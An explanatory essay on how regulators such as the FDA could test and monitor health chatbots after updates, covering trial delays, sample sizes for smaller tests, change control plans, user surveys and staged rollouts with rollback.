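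How much users lose while a trial delays a new chatbot depends on whether it is better than the current one, which the trial is meant to determine. Suppose a million people a week use a chatbot to decide where to seek care, and a new version would raise the share who decide correctly by two percentage points. Delaying its release for an eight-week trial would mean 160,000 fewer correct decisions. If the new version instead lowered the share by two points, releasing it without a trial would mean 20,000 fewer correct decisions every week, and more than a million fewer if nobody noticed for a year. A modest delay is reasonable when developers can't tell whether the new version is better or worse, but it is harder to justify for a small change that has already passed the quicker tests.

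### Smaller tests after an update

A required trial doesn't have to be repeated in full for each new version. Suppose that 60% of people using the current version choose the right disposition. If a new version is just as good, testers need about 300 responses per version for an 80% chance of showing that it is no more than ten percentage points worse. For a margin of five points, they need about 1,200 per version. The Oxford trial collected around 300 responses a week, so the smaller test, with about 600 responses in total, would take about two weeks. Both sample sizes assume independent responses, and a test that reused a few scenarios would need more.

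Repeated tests like this can allow a slow decline. With a ten-point margin, five updates in a row could each make users' results four points worse and still pass, for a total drop of 20 points. Testers can prevent this by comparing each version with the results of the original full trial instead of with the previous version.

The FDA already has a procedure that could include such tests. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI device describes which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the agency has accepted the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. A plan for a health chatbot could require testing it on the emergency scenarios after every update and running a small trial with human users whenever the underlying model changes. This works only if the maker knows about the change, and a company that uses another developer's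 model may not. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how such companies could detect and respond to updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

### Monitoring instead of proof

The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Its TEMPO pilot programme already lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

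Replacing a trial with monitoring is reasonable only if the monitoring can detect the harm that the trial would have found. Scanning conversations for false statements can't do that, because the harm may occur after the conversation ends. For example, if a woman with a headache reads that she should lie down and then collapses, her last message may thank the chatbot, and the conversation may contain no record of the collapse.

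A company would have to ask users what they did after talking to the chatbot. Each week, 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT, so OpenAI could invite one in 10,000 of them, or 30,000 people, to take a survey. Even if only 5% replied, it would hear from 1,500 people a week, more than took part in the Oxford trial. The survey would still miss much of the serious harm, so the company would also need other data, such as hospital records that users had agreed to share.

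Releasing a new version to a random half of users at first would add a comparison group and avoid exposing the other half if something went wrong. A company can also reverse a chatbot update faster than it can withdraw a drug, returning everyone to the previous version within hours. That limits how many people a bad update can reach, provided the company has decided beforehand which result would make it withdraw the update.
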